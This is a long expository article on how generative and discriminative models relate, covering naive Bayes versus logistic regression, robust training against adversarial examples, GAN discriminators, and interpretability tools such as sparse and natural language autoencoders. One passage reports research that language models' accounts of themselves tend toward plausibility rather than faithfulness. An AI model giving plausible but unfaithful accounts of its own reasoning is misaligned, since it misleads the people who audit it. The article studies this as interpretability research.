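# How Generative and Discriminative Models Converged, and What That Means for Interpreting Them

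## Generative models, discriminative models and the tools for looking inside them

In machine learning, a generative model describes which inputs are common, which are rare and, if the data are labeled, what the inputs with each label look like. A discriminative model covers only the step from an input to its label. The distinction comes from the study of classifiers, programs that sort inputs such as emails, photographs or stars into classes, where it began as a choice between two kinds of program. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure tunes on many examples. Neural networks have blurred the distinction because training one for either job often leaves it able to do part of the other.

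This matters for interpretability research, which tries to work out what a trained network computes. Researchers usually treat the output of an interpretability tool as evidence about how a classifier reaches its answers. If the network also contains a model of the data, the output may instead be evidence about that model.

### Two routes to a label

Ting (2025), in *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy*, explains the difference between discriminative and generative models with an analogy to languages. Someone who only has to tell German from Portuguese can rely on a few contrasts, such as harder consonants in German and more nasal sounds in Portuguese. Someone who speaks both languages can also tell them apart, and can form new sentences and recognise dialects, but has had to learn far more. If both people hear Finnish, the first can only answer German or Portuguese, and may do so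 with near certainty, while the fluent speaker notices that it is neither.

Write x for the input and y for the label. Ng and Jordan, in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, define a discriminative classifier as one that models p(y|x), the probability of the label given the input, or that learns a bare map from inputs to labels. A generative classifier models the joint probability p(x,y), usually as p(x|y), the probability of the input among things with that label, times p(y), how common the label is. (The wider term "generative model" also covers models of p(x) alone, with no labels anywhere.) Bayes' rule connects the two:

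p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

The denominator p(x) is the probability of the input whatever its label, which is the sum of p(x|y) p(y) over all labels. A generative model with labels therefore contains everything a classifier needs. Since p(x) is the same for every label, the classifier can ignore it and pick the label with the largest p(x|y) p(y), or simply the largest p(x|y) if all labels are equally common. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) points out that classifying this way requires one evaluation of the model per class.

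p(x) cannot be recovered from p(y|x). Suppose German and Portuguese are equally common, and a sentence has probability 10⁻⁶ under a model of German and 10⁻⁸ under a model of Portuguese. Bayes' rule gives a 99% probability that the sentence is German. If a Finnish sentence has probability 10⁻²⁰ under the German model and 10⁻²² under the Portuguese one, Bayes' rule again gives 99% for German. The two sentences' values of p(x) differ by a factor of a hundred trillion, but p(y|x) is the same because it depends only on the ratio between the probabilities under the two models. Any distribution over inputs is compatible with a given p(y|x).

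The same gap appears in training. Taking logarithms,

log p(x,y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x)

Generative training raises log p(x, y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x) over the training examples, while discriminative training raises only the log p(y|x) term. Bishop and Lasserre (2007) note in *Generative or Discriminative?* that unlabeled examples can therefore improve a generative model, through log p(x), but have no influence on a discriminative one.

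For a long time, most researchers thought the omission was wise. Ng and Jordan quote the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's advice to "never solve a more general problem as an intermediate step", but they also found that a generative classifier can reach its final error level with fewer training examples, though that level is higher than a discriminative classifier's. Bishop and Lasserre attribute the lower accuracy of generative classifiers to the fact that the assumed distribution never exactly matches the true one, which causes errors in the labels. Generative classifiers may have an advantage on the many datasets that contain spurious features, which correlate with the label in the training examples but have nothing to do with the class, such as snow in the background of every husky photo. According to *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), a discriminative classifier can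 satisfy its training objective using only a few such features, whereas a generative classifier has to account for the whole input, including the dog.

A classifier's formula alone does not show whether it came from modelling both classes or from fitting a boundary between them. Ting works through the case of two classes whose inputs follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with different centres and the same spread. Applying Bayes' rule to these distributions gives exactly the formula of logistic regression, the textbook discriminative classifier, which fits the boundary without modelling either class.

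### Three meanings of "generative"

The blog post *A Cleaner Way to Categorize Probabilistic Models* criticizes the way people now call almost any model "generative" if it is not discriminative. People use the word in at least three senses, and a model can be generative in one sense but not in another.

In the sense above, a generative model captures a distribution over inputs. Naive Bayes, an old and simple method used in spam filters, is generative in this sense, though it isn't marketed as generative AI. "Generative" can also mean that a model can produce samples, new examples that resemble the data. Most models of a distribution can do this, but some do it much more easily than others, and some come with no sampling procedure. A generative adversarial network (GAN), by contrast, turns random noise into an image in a single pass but offers no formula for the probability of any particular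 image. An energy-based model gives each input a number, its energy, with lower energy meaning higher probability, and drawing a sample from it takes a long chain of small random moves.

Finally, "generative AI" is a name for a class of products that includes chatbots and image generators. It describes what the products make for customers and doesn't specify which probability the network models. Large language models add to the confusion because they fit all three meanings. They assign a probability to any text, they write text, and companies sell them as generative AI. Only the meaning "models a distribution" distinguishes a generative model from a discriminative one.

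### Logits, densities and scores

A classifier network ends in one raw number per class, the logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total:

p(y=i|x) = exp(fᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

where fᵢ(x) is the logit of class i. Logits of 3, 1 and 0 become 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. Logits of 13, 11 and 10 become exactly the same percentages, since softmax depends only on the differences. With two classes the difference between the logits is the logarithm of the odds, so a lead of 2 means odds of about 7.4 to 1. Training on labels alone does nothing to fix the level that all the logits share, and this spare freedom is what later allowed researchers to read logits as a density over inputs.

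Every layer of the network between the input and the logits produces a list of numbers, called activations. The pattern of activations that encodes an input is the network's representation of that input.

A density is the continuous version of a probability. In a continuous space of images, any exact image has probability zero, so image models use probability per unit of volume, which is high where data are plentiful and low where they are sparse. Many networks give only an unnormalised density, which is correct up to a constant factor. This constant can't be computed in practice because it involves a sum over every possible image.

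The score avoids that problem. *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* (Song and Ermon, 2019) defines it as ∇ₓ log p(x), the gradient of the log-density with respect to the input. Taking the gradient removes the unknown constant. For an image, the score has one number per pixel, and together these numbers give the direction in which the log-density increases fastest. A program can turn a random starting image into a sample from the distribution by repeatedly taking a small step along the score and adding a little random noise, a procedure called Langevin dynamics.

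### Adversarial examples and robust training

An adversarial example is an input that looks almost the same as an ordinary one but that the network gets wrong. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a network to read handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy, and a simple one-step attack brought it down to 6.4%. Their remedy was to train on the attacks themselves:

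min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x+δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, L for the loss (a measure of how wrong the prediction is), E for the average over the training data, and δ for a change to the input. S is the set of permitted changes, which typically alter each pixel's value by at most a fixed amount ε. The inner maximization searches for the permitted change that increases the loss most, and the outer minimization adjusts the parameters to keep the loss low even under that change.

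Projected gradient descent handles the inner part:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The attack starts from a random point close to the original image. For each pixel, it computes whether brightening or darkening would raise the loss, and moves the pixel by a small step α in that direction. The projection Π then brings any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back within that limit, and the cycle repeats. (The method is called "descent" because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.) For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 within a limit of 8, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. For the digits, they used forty steps of 0.01 within a limit of 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. After the attack, the network takes an ordinary training step on the altered image with its true label.

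The digit network trained this way kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest version of the attack. The photograph network reached 45.8% under attack and 87.3% on untouched images, compared with 95.2% on untouched images for the same architecture with ordinary training. Projected gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find the worst possible change. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is decent evidence that much worse changes are hard to find by following gradients, but it doesn't prove that none exist.

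Mądry and colleagues use "adversarial training" to mean training a classifier on real images that have been altered, within a fixed distance, to fool it. Song and Ermon use the same phrase for the training of GANs, in which a generator makes whole images from noise, a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones, and each network improves against the other. The unambiguous names are "robust training" for the first method and "GAN training" for the second.

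### Tools for looking inside

The attack above relies on the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Researchers use a similar gradient to interpret networks. This input gradient measures how much a tiny change to each pixel would alter one of the network's outputs, usually the logit of the predicted class. Researchers plot the gradient as a map, with large values shown as bright spots, and read those spots as the pixels that mattered.

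Feature visualisation searches for an image that produces a high value in a chosen logit or internal unit. The researcher keeps the network fixed, starts from noise or a blank image, and changes the pixels step by step to increase that value. The resulting image is supposed to show what the logit or unit responds to. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, observe that this procedure closely resembles Langevin dynamics without the noise, and therefore doubt that such images reveal much about how a classifier tells classes apart.

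Other tools examine the representation. A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations, for instance to predict whether a photograph was taken indoors. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in a form that is easy to extract, but the network may not use it.

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to look for structure without choosing a question in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) explains the method plainly. An autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild its input from an internal code. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and is penalized for using many at once, so it rebuilds each activation from just a few. These features often correspond to something a person can name, such as a place or a grammatical pattern, but the training rewards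 only accurate rebuilding from few features. A person or another model names each feature afterwards by looking at the inputs on which it is most active, and the name may describe something that merely tends to accompany what the feature does.

Researchers can test a feature's label by intervening on the feature. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, who asked the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and put one for California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". If the label "Texas" had been wrong, the swap would most likely have failed. The features came from a substitute network that the researchers had trained to imitate the original model, but the changed answer came from the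 original model itself.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. They warn against asking people to rate faithfulness, because anyone who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They also warn against judging faithfulness by whether an explanation helps users. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model and do better at their task, even though the highlights had no connection to the model's reasoning. Unfaithful explanations are especially dangerous in court, where a judge might mistake a persuasive account of a reoffending prediction for the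 real grounds. Because every explanation simplifies, Jacovi and Goldberg expect almost none to be perfectly faithful, and propose measuring faithfulness by degree.

Explanations in fluent prose make the difference easy to forget. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train language models pushes their accounts of themselves towards plausibility. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a tool that describes a language model's activations in English. One copy of the model writes the description, another rebuilds the activation from it, and training rewards a close match. Šekrst and Geld object that a sentence can identify an activation without correctly describing what it does, much as a nickname can pick out a person. An experiment by Chalnev, cited in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), supports their objection.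 The descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. Bazzani and Mossing's *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that prolonged training can make the tool worse at some auditing tasks. Anthropic acknowledges that the descriptions sometimes contain invented details, and tries to confirm findings by independent methods.

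In a network that does two jobs, even a faithful explanation leaves something open. Suppose an input gradient lights up the ears in a photograph of a dog. Perhaps a change to the ears would make "cat" more likely. Perhaps it would only make the picture a less typical photograph, with the label as secure as before. For a model of inputs and labels together, the gradient contains both effects:

∇ₓ log p(x,y) = ∇ₓ log p(y|x) + ∇ₓ log p(x)

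The term with p(y|x) concerns the choice between labels, and the term with p(x) is the score. A map of their sum can be accurate and still mislead anyone who thinks it explains only the choice between labels. So when a tool is applied to a network that may have learned more than its labels, it matters whether the output reflects the network's decision or its model of the data.

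## The original comparison of naive Bayes with logistic regression

Naive Bayes and logistic regression are simple enough that researchers can write down exactly what each has learned. Under the right assumptions, they classify with the same formula and differ only in how training determines the numbers in it. Statisticians and computer scientists have therefore long used the pair to study what generative training changes.

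### One formula, two ways to fit it

Suppose each input belongs to a class y, either 0 or 1, and consists of n features x₁ to xₙ, such as the presence or absence of n words in an email. Naive Bayes assumes that the features are independent within each class, so the probability of the whole input given its class is a product of one-feature probabilities, p(x₁|y) × … × p(xₙ|y). Training can estimate each of these separately. For the word "invoice", it only has to count how often the word appears in spam and in other mail. The method is called naive because the independence assumption is nearly always false. Even within one class, an email that contains "invoice" is more likely to contain "payment".

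With Bayes' rule, the log-odds of class 1 become a sum with one term per feature:

log [p(y=1|x) / p(y=0|x)] = log [p(y=1) / p(y=0)] + Σₖ log [p(xₖ|y=1) / p(xₖ|y=0)]

A term is positive if the feature's value is more common in class 1, and the classifier chooses class 1 if the total is above zero. Logistic regression skips the distributions and writes the log-odds directly as a weighted sum:

log [p(y=1|x) / p(y=0|x)] = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ

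Training picks the weights and the constant b that make the correct labels in the training data as probable as possible.

The two formulas coincide in the Gaussian case that Ting worked through. If each feature has the same variance σ² in both classes, its naive Bayes term is linear in xₖ. *Discriminative classification with generative features* (Terner, Petersen and Wang, 2025) derives the slope as (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ², the difference between the class means divided by the variance. Ng and Jordan call two such classifiers a generative-discriminative pair, which is one family of models with two training objectives.

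### What the weights mean

If a single feature is normally distributed with variance 1 in each class, with mean 0 in class 0 and mean 2 in class 1, and the classes are equally common, the log-odds of class 1 are 2x − 2. They are zero at x = 1, halfway between the means. At x = 3 they are 4, which gives class 1 a probability of 0.982. Given enough data, logistic regression fits the same line for the log-odds.

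If we add an exact copy of the feature, naive Bayes counts it as independent evidence and adds 2x − 2 a second time, even though the copy contains no new information. At x = 3, the log-odds rise to 8 and the probability to 0.9997. Logistic regression's log-odds stay at 4, because higher log-odds would make it overconfident on the training examples. O’Connor (2020), in *Logistic Regression Classifiers*, attributes this to logistic regression learning all its weights jointly.

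With only this feature, double counting changes the confidence but not the label, since 4x − 4 is also zero at x = 1. With other features, it can change the label too. If an independent feature contributes −6, the correct total is 4 − 6 = −2, which gives class 0. Naive Bayes counts the copied feature twice, gets 8 − 6 = 2, and predicts class 1.

The two models also weight the copies differently. Naive Bayes gives each copy a weight of 2, the same as the feature had on its own, because the weight depends only on that feature's means and variance. In logistic regression, the two weights only have to add up to 2, so weights of 1 and 1, 2 and 0, or 5 and −3 all give the same prediction for every input. Penalizing large weights, as is common, would give 1 and 1, half the original weight for each copy, even though the feature's relation to the classes hasn't changed.

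A logistic weight can also be large for a feature that is independent of the class. Suppose one microphone records the signal from the example above plus a hum with variance 1, and another records only the hum. The best decision rule subtracts the hum, so the log-odds are 2x₁ − 2x₂ − 2, and logistic regression gives the hum a weight of −2. Naive Bayes gives it a weight of zero, because the hum has the same distribution in both classes. The −2 accurately describes how the decision uses the hum, but it doesn't mean that class 1 has less hum.

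Neuroscientists meet this problem when they train linear classifiers on brain scans. *Network-level enrichment provides a framework for biological interpretation of machine learning results* warns that interpreting the raw weights biologically can be severely misleading. Haufe and colleagues developed a common remedy, which converts the weights into a description of the data. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* gives the formula as a = Σw, where w is the list of weights and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. For the two microphones, the conversion turns weights of 2 and −2 into values of 4 and 0, which correctly removes the hum.

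A naive Bayes weight describes how a feature's values differ between the classes, whereas a logistic regression weight describes how the decision changes when that feature changes and the others stay fixed. The logistic regression weight therefore depends on which other features the model includes.

### How much data each method needs

In 1975 the statistician Bradley Efron compared logistic regression with linear discriminant analysis, a generative classifier that fits a Gaussian to each class with a shared covariance matrix. Unlike naive Bayes, linear discriminant analysis allows for correlated features. Efron assumed that the data are Gaussian and calculated how quickly each method approaches the best possible boundary as the data grow. Logistic regression was typically between one half and two thirds as efficient, so it needs roughly one and a half to two times as many examples to do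 equally well. A correct generative model uses information in the inputs that logistic regression does not use.

Real data rarely fit the naive Bayes model. Ng and Jordan show that the final error of logistic regression is then no higher than that of naive Bayes. Both methods draw a linear boundary, and the version of logistic regression in their proof finds the best one because it minimizes classification errors directly. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) object in *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* that minimizing errors directly is impractical. In practice, logistic regression maximizes the probability of the labels instead.

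Naive Bayes learns faster at first because it estimates each feature separately. Logistic regression needs on the order of n examples, where n is the number of features, because it fits all the weights together. Naive Bayes estimates about 2n separate probabilities, one per feature and class. After m examples of a class, the chance that a given estimate for that class is wrong by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²m), so the chance that any of the estimates is that wrong is at most 4n·exp(−2ε²m). m only has to grow like log n to hold this chance constant as n grows. By this bound, about 2,260 examples per class are enough to estimate all the probabilities for a thousand features to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, and about 3,640 are enough for a million features.

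Accurate estimates don't guarantee accurate predictions, because n small errors can add up. The log n result needs the log-odds to be far from zero for most inputs, so that the accumulated error rarely changes their sign. Ng and Jordan show that this holds if the features are independent within each class and a fixed fraction of them carry information about the label. They also show that somewhat weaker conditions are enough. These conditions don't cover a problem with a million features of which only ten matter.

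They tested the prediction on 15 standard datasets, with tasks such as telling handwritten digits apart and predicting which houses cost more than the median. For each training-set size, they averaged the error over 1,000 random splits into training and test data. Naive Bayes usually did better with little training data, but logistic regression caught up as the training set grew and often overtook it. In a few cases, mostly on very small datasets, logistic regression never caught up.

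Efron had found the generative method only modestly more efficient. Ng and Jordan attribute the difference between his result and theirs partly to the covariance matrix. Estimating a full matrix takes on the order of n examples, which removes the advantage that naive Bayes gets from assuming independence.

Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on “On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers”*, repeated the experiments and were less convinced. Naive Bayes did better with little data and logistic regression did better with plenty on all eight datasets with continuous features, but on only three of the seven with discrete features. With linear discriminant analysis in place of naive Bayes, the same pattern appeared on six of the eight continuous datasets. In simulations where the data matched the generative model's assumptions, the generative classifier was best at every training-set size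 tested, as Efron's result would suggest. Where the data were strongly skewed, logistic regression generally did better, and there was no convincing sign that the generative classifier learned faster.

Xue and Titterington also object that naive Bayes assumes independent features while logistic regression does not, so comparing the two mixes the effect of generative training with the effect of a bad assumption. This is a fair objection to treating Ng and Jordan's result as a law about all generative classifiers. Ng and Jordan's explanation of why naive Bayes learns quickly still holds, but it depends heavily on the independence assumption.

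### Early blends

If generative training helps when there are few labels and discriminative training helps when there are many, combining them might work better than either alone. In *Classification with Hybrid Generative/Discriminative Models*, Raina, Shen and colleagues (2003) trained most of a model's parameters generatively and the few others discriminatively. Other researchers maximized a weighted average of log p(x,y) and log p(y|x).

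Minka (2005), in *Discriminative models, not discriminative training*, argued that people had misdescribed what happens when they train a generative model to predict labels. A probabilistic model has only one correct likelihood, Minka held, so a change of objective really amounts to a change of model. The new model has two sets of parameters of the same kind:

q(x,y) = p(y|x,θ) · p(x|θ′)

Here θ predicts the label and θ′ describes the inputs. If the two sets of parameters are independent, training θ is ordinary discriminative training, and if they must be equal, the result is the original generative model.

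Lasserre, Bishop and Minka (2006), in *Principled Hybrids of Generative and Discriminative Models*, used this to build a continuous range of models between the two extremes. They linked the two parameter sets with a prior, a preference among parameter values set before seeing any data. In the simplest version, the prior penalizes the distance between the sets by subtracting ‖θ − θ′‖²/2σ² from the quantity that training maximizes. A tiny σ forces the sets together, which gives the generative model, and a huge σ lets them vary independently, which gives the discriminative one. At intermediate values, unlabeled examples change θ′, and the prior pulls θ toward it. Unlike these hybrids, the weighted average of objectives is not derived from a well-defined model.

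Bishop and Lasserre illustrate the benefit with two classes of points in the plane. Both clouds of points are stretched horizontally, but the model represents them as round. Each class has 200 training points, but only two have labels. The generative extreme fits the overall shape of the data but places its boundary at right angles to the correct one. The discriminative extreme uses only the four labeled points and does not capture the stretching. A model between the two extremes is the most accurate. A model in between was also the most accurate on photographs of eight kinds of object, including cows, faces and motorbikes, when five of the 50 training images per class had labels. Models in between need twice as many parameters and more computation.

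Having separate parameters helps interpretation because a researcher can examine θ to study the decision and θ′ to study the model of the inputs. But θ needs careful reading, because it still has the form of class means and variances even where training no longer makes it match the data. Means of −9 and 11 with a variance of 10 give log-odds of 2x − 2, the same as the means of 0 and 2 with a variance of 1 in the earlier example. A discriminative objective gives both settings the same score, so a parameter called "the mean of class 1" may be far from the examples of class 1. Later hybrids, such as classifiers trained as energy-based models, use a single network for both the decision and the model of the inputs, so they don't have separate θ and θ′ to examine.

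Terner and colleagues propose a simpler blend called Smart Bayes. It feeds the naive Bayes term for each feature into logistic regression, which learns a weight for each term. Naive Bayes is the special case in which every weight is 1. If a feature is duplicated, Smart Bayes can give each copy a weight of one half to avoid counting the evidence twice. On simulated data with 32 correlated features, it always beat logistic regression, and it beat naive Bayes once the training set was large. It often beat both on real datasets, most of them from Ng and Jordan's collection.

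### The comparison repeated with transformers

Most current text classifiers are transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative? Revisiting Text Classification in the Era of Transformers*, repeated the old comparison with five ways of training them:

- The encoder is the discriminative model. It reads the text and outputs a probability for each label.
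- The autoregressive model is a true generative classifier. It reads the label first and then predicts the text word by word.
- A variant of it puts the label at the end, so it models the text and then predicts the label in a single pass.
- The masked language model learns to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides. To classify, it fills in the blank after "The label is".
- The diffusion model learns to restore text from versions in which more and more words are hidden, and fills in the label in the same way.

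Kasa and colleagues count the last three as generative or "pseudo-generative". All the models started from random parameters, without pretraining. The nine datasets included news articles, film reviews and tweets about finance. Training sets ranged from 128 examples to the full dataset, which had between about 7,000 and 120,000 examples. The researchers trained each model with 1, 6 and 12 layers and ran every setting three times, for a total of 2,835 training runs.

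| Size | Little data | Plenty of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | All close to random guessing | Encoder best |
| 6 layers | Diffusion best | Encoder overtakes diffusion |
| 12 layers | Autoregressive and diffusion beat the encoder | Masked language model best |

The old trade-off still holds in part. At 6 layers, diffusion and the encoder show roughly the trade-off Ng and Jordan would have predicted. At 1 layer it disappears, because the generative models never perform well enough to lead on little data. At 12 layers the generative models again lead on little data, but with plenty of data the masked language model outperforms the encoder on all nine datasets.

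That result supports generative classifiers less than it may appear to, because the masked language model predicts the label directly from the text, as a discriminative model does, and never compares the probability of the text under each label. Unlike the encoder, it also had to learn to predict the words. Kasa and colleagues suggest that this extra task works like pretraining and leads the network to solutions that generalize better to new text. The position of the label in the autoregressive models had a similar effect. With the label at the end, the model did worse when data was scarce and better when it was plentiful.

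Kasa and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. On film reviews with five grades of sentiment, the 12-layer encoder was well calibrated at every data size, while the masked language model was well calibrated only with a lot of data. A duplicated feature can make naive Bayes, a generative classifier, poorly calibrated, but nobody has shown that the same mechanism operates in transformers.

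Generative training didn't reliably protect against noise either. Random words had to replace 35.6% of a text before the 12-layer diffusion model's score fell by a tenth, compared with 32.2% for the encoder and 28.9% for the autoregressive model. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* had found generative classifiers more robust, but its tests changed which spurious features went with which label. A model can be robust to that change without being robust to random word replacement.

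## What the two networks of a GAN learn

Naive Bayes and logistic regression are two ways of training the same formula. A GAN instead uses separate networks for its generative and discriminative models, the generator G and the discriminator D. The generator turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z). The discriminator takes an image x and outputs D(x), an estimate of the probability that x came from the training data and not from the generator. The discriminator is an ordinary two-class classifier, except that the images in one of its classes change as the generator improves.

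### GAN training step by step

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, gave both networks a single objective, which the discriminator's training raises and the generator's training lowers:

min over G of max over D of E[ log D(x) ] + E[ log(1 − D(G(z))) ]

The first average runs over real images x and the second over noise z. One round of training goes as follows:

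1. Draw a batch of real images and a batch of noise, and run the noise through the generator.
2. Adjust the discriminator's parameters to raise the objective, so that D moves towards 1 on the real images and towards 0 on the generated ones.
3. Draw new noise and adjust the generator's parameters to lower log(1 − D(G(z))), leaving the discriminator as it is.

The generator never receives a real image, so it learns about the data only through the gradient of the discriminator's output with respect to the pixels of a generated image. This gradient shows how to change those pixels so that the discriminator rates the image as more likely to be real. Researchers plot the same quantity, called an input gradient, to explain classifiers.

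In practice, Goodfellow and colleagues changed the third step, training the generator to raise log D(G(z)) instead of lowering log(1 − D(G(z))). Both objectives have the same endpoint, but the new one gives a much stronger gradient early in training, when the discriminator assigns generated images a near-zero probability of being real. If D is 0.001, a small increase in the discriminator's logit changes log(1 − D) by only a thousandth of that increase, but changes log D by nearly all of it.

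### The best discriminator

Suppose the generator stays fixed. At an image x, let a be the density of real images and b the density of generated ones. The discriminator's output at x contributes a·log D + b·log(1 − D) to the objective. The derivative with respect to D is a/D − b/(1 − D), which is zero when D = a/(a + b). The best discriminator is therefore

D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_gen(x))

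If an input has density 0.6 under p_data and 0.2 under p_gen, D is 0.75. The logit, log(D/(1 − D)), equals log(p_data/p_gen), which here is log 3, or about 1.1. A classifier trained only on the labels "real" and "generated" thus carries information about the density of its inputs.

The best discriminator's output depends only on the ratio of p_data to p_gen, so densities of 0.006 and 0.002 also give 0.75. Recovering p_data from that output would require p_gen, which a GAN doesn't compute. The gradient of the discriminator's logit with respect to the input also depends on both densities. It equals ∇ₓ log p_data(x) − ∇ₓ log p_gen(x), the score of the data minus the score of the generator. A bright spot on a map of this gradient may therefore reflect what photographs look like or what this particular generator gets wrong.

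As the generator improves, the discriminator's output becomes less informative. If p_gen equals p_data, the best discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere, so its logit is 0 and its input gradient vanishes. Goodfellow and colleagues show that the objective then equals −log 4, the lowest value any generator can reach against the best discriminator. Any mismatch between the two distributions adds twice their Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of difference that is zero only when they are identical. At the ideal endpoint, a discriminator trained on bedrooms would output the same constant as one trained on faces.

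The convergence proof assumes that both models can be any function and that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step. Goodfellow (2015), in *On Distinguishability Criteria for Estimating Generative Models*, points out that the proof doesn't guarantee convergence for real networks, whose training could oscillate instead. Experiments are therefore needed to determine what a real discriminator has learned by the time training stops.

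### Reusing the discriminator's features

Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained a GAN called DCGAN on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, without using its labels. They then ran the CIFAR-10 photographs through the discriminator and trained a linear classifier on the activations from all its convolutional layers. The classifier reached 82.8% accuracy, slightly above the 82.0% of the best method based on clustering. On house numbers from street photographs, with only 1,000 labeled examples, the same approach had an error rate of 22.5%, compared with 28.9% for a network with the same architecture that learned from the labels alone.

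In a discriminator trained on images of bedrooms, some features responded to beds and windows, while filters with random weights responded to nothing recognisable. As with any linear probe, these results don't show that the discriminator uses information about objects to tell real images from generated ones.

Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, made one network do both jobs. They took a classifier with K classes and added one more for generated images. Labeled images train it in the usual way. An unlabeled real image only has to fall into any of the K real classes, and a generated image has to fall into the extra one. Since softmax depends only on differences between logits, they could fix the logit of the extra class at 0, which gives

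D(x) = Z(x) / (Z(x) + 1), where Z(x) = Σₖ exp(lₖ(x))

and lₖ is the logit of real class k. The level that the real-class logits share, which ordinary training leaves free, now determines whether an image counts as real. Logits of 3, 1 and 0 give a 96% probability that the image is real. Subtracting 5 from each leaves the relative probabilities of the three real classes unchanged but lowers the probability that the image is real to 14%. At the optimum, Z(x) equals p_data(x)/p_gen(x), so the differences between the logits give the label and their level gives the density ratio. Classifiers trained as energy-based models treat the same sum as an unnormalised density.

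With 1,000 labeled house numbers, this classifier's error rate was 8.1%. Strangely, the better classifiers came with worse generators. One technique produced handwritten digits that people could tell from real ones only 52.4% of the time, barely better than guessing. Another produced digits that were clearly fake, but it led to a better classifier.

*Good Semi-supervised Learning That Requires a Bad GAN* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2017) explains why. If the generator is perfect, the best value of Z is 1 everywhere. A flexible network can achieve that with any class probabilities by shifting all the logits together, so the unlabeled and generated images don't constrain the boundaries between classes. A generator whose images fall in the gaps between classes is more useful, because training then pushes all the real-class logits down in the gaps, and the boundaries end up there. Dai and colleagues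 prove this for a generator that covers all the gaps, under some assumptions about the data and how well training goes. *How Does GAN-based Semi-supervised Learning Work?* (2020) argues that this requirement is too strict, and that an imperfect generator that puts some points between real examples is enough.

This affects how to read the logits, because a good classifier of this kind may have been trained against a deliberately poor generator. A high Z then means that an image is much more common in the data than among that generator's images, but the image could still be rare in the data.

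### A discriminator that memorised its training set

Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, trained much larger GANs on ImageNet, which they called BigGANs. The trained discriminators classified over 98% of the training photographs as real, but only 50 to 55% of real photographs not used in training. Brock and colleagues concluded that the discriminator memorises the training set, which they consider compatible with its role of providing a useful learning signal for the generator. Using a smaller discriminator, or randomly switching off some of its units during training, should make memorising harder, but both made training worse.

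The objective encourages the discriminator to memorise its training images. The derivation of the best discriminator treats p_data as a smooth distribution over all possible photographs, but training uses only a finite list of them. The best discriminator for that list gives a value near 1 to every image on it, but not necessarily to other photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues had already warned that fully optimising the discriminator on a finite dataset would lead to overfitting.

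A discriminator that accepted only memorised images would reject almost every new one, so the figure of 50 to 55% is surprisingly far from 0%. Because all the new photographs were real, 50% is chance level only if the discriminator also accepts about half of the generated images. Its loss approached zero during training, which requires it to reject nearly all of them. This suggests that the discriminator learned something that carries over to new photographs, although Brock and colleagues call the result no better than random guessing. The forum post *GAN Discriminators Don’t Generalize?* explains the figure differently, proposing that the output is essentially arbitrary for images unlike anything in training.

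Memorisation makes the discriminator's features hard to label. A feature that is active on a training photograph of a bed may respond to beds in general, only to details of that photograph, or to something that the current generator fails to draw. Looking at the training images that activate the feature most won't separate these possibilities, so a researcher needs photographs that the network has never processed. DCGAN's features passed one such test when they helped to classify CIFAR-10 images, which were not used to train the GAN. Features can therefore generalise, but DCGAN was a smaller and earlier network than BigGAN, and its success doesn't tell us which of BigGAN's features do.

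### Finding objects inside the generator

*GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) studies generators because a generator has to represent everything needed to approximate the data, while a discriminator only has to capture the difference between real and generated images. The GANs it examines generate scenes such as kitchens, churches and conference rooms. Each layer of the generator contains many units, 512 in the layers studied most closely, and each unit produces a coarse map of its activity across the image.

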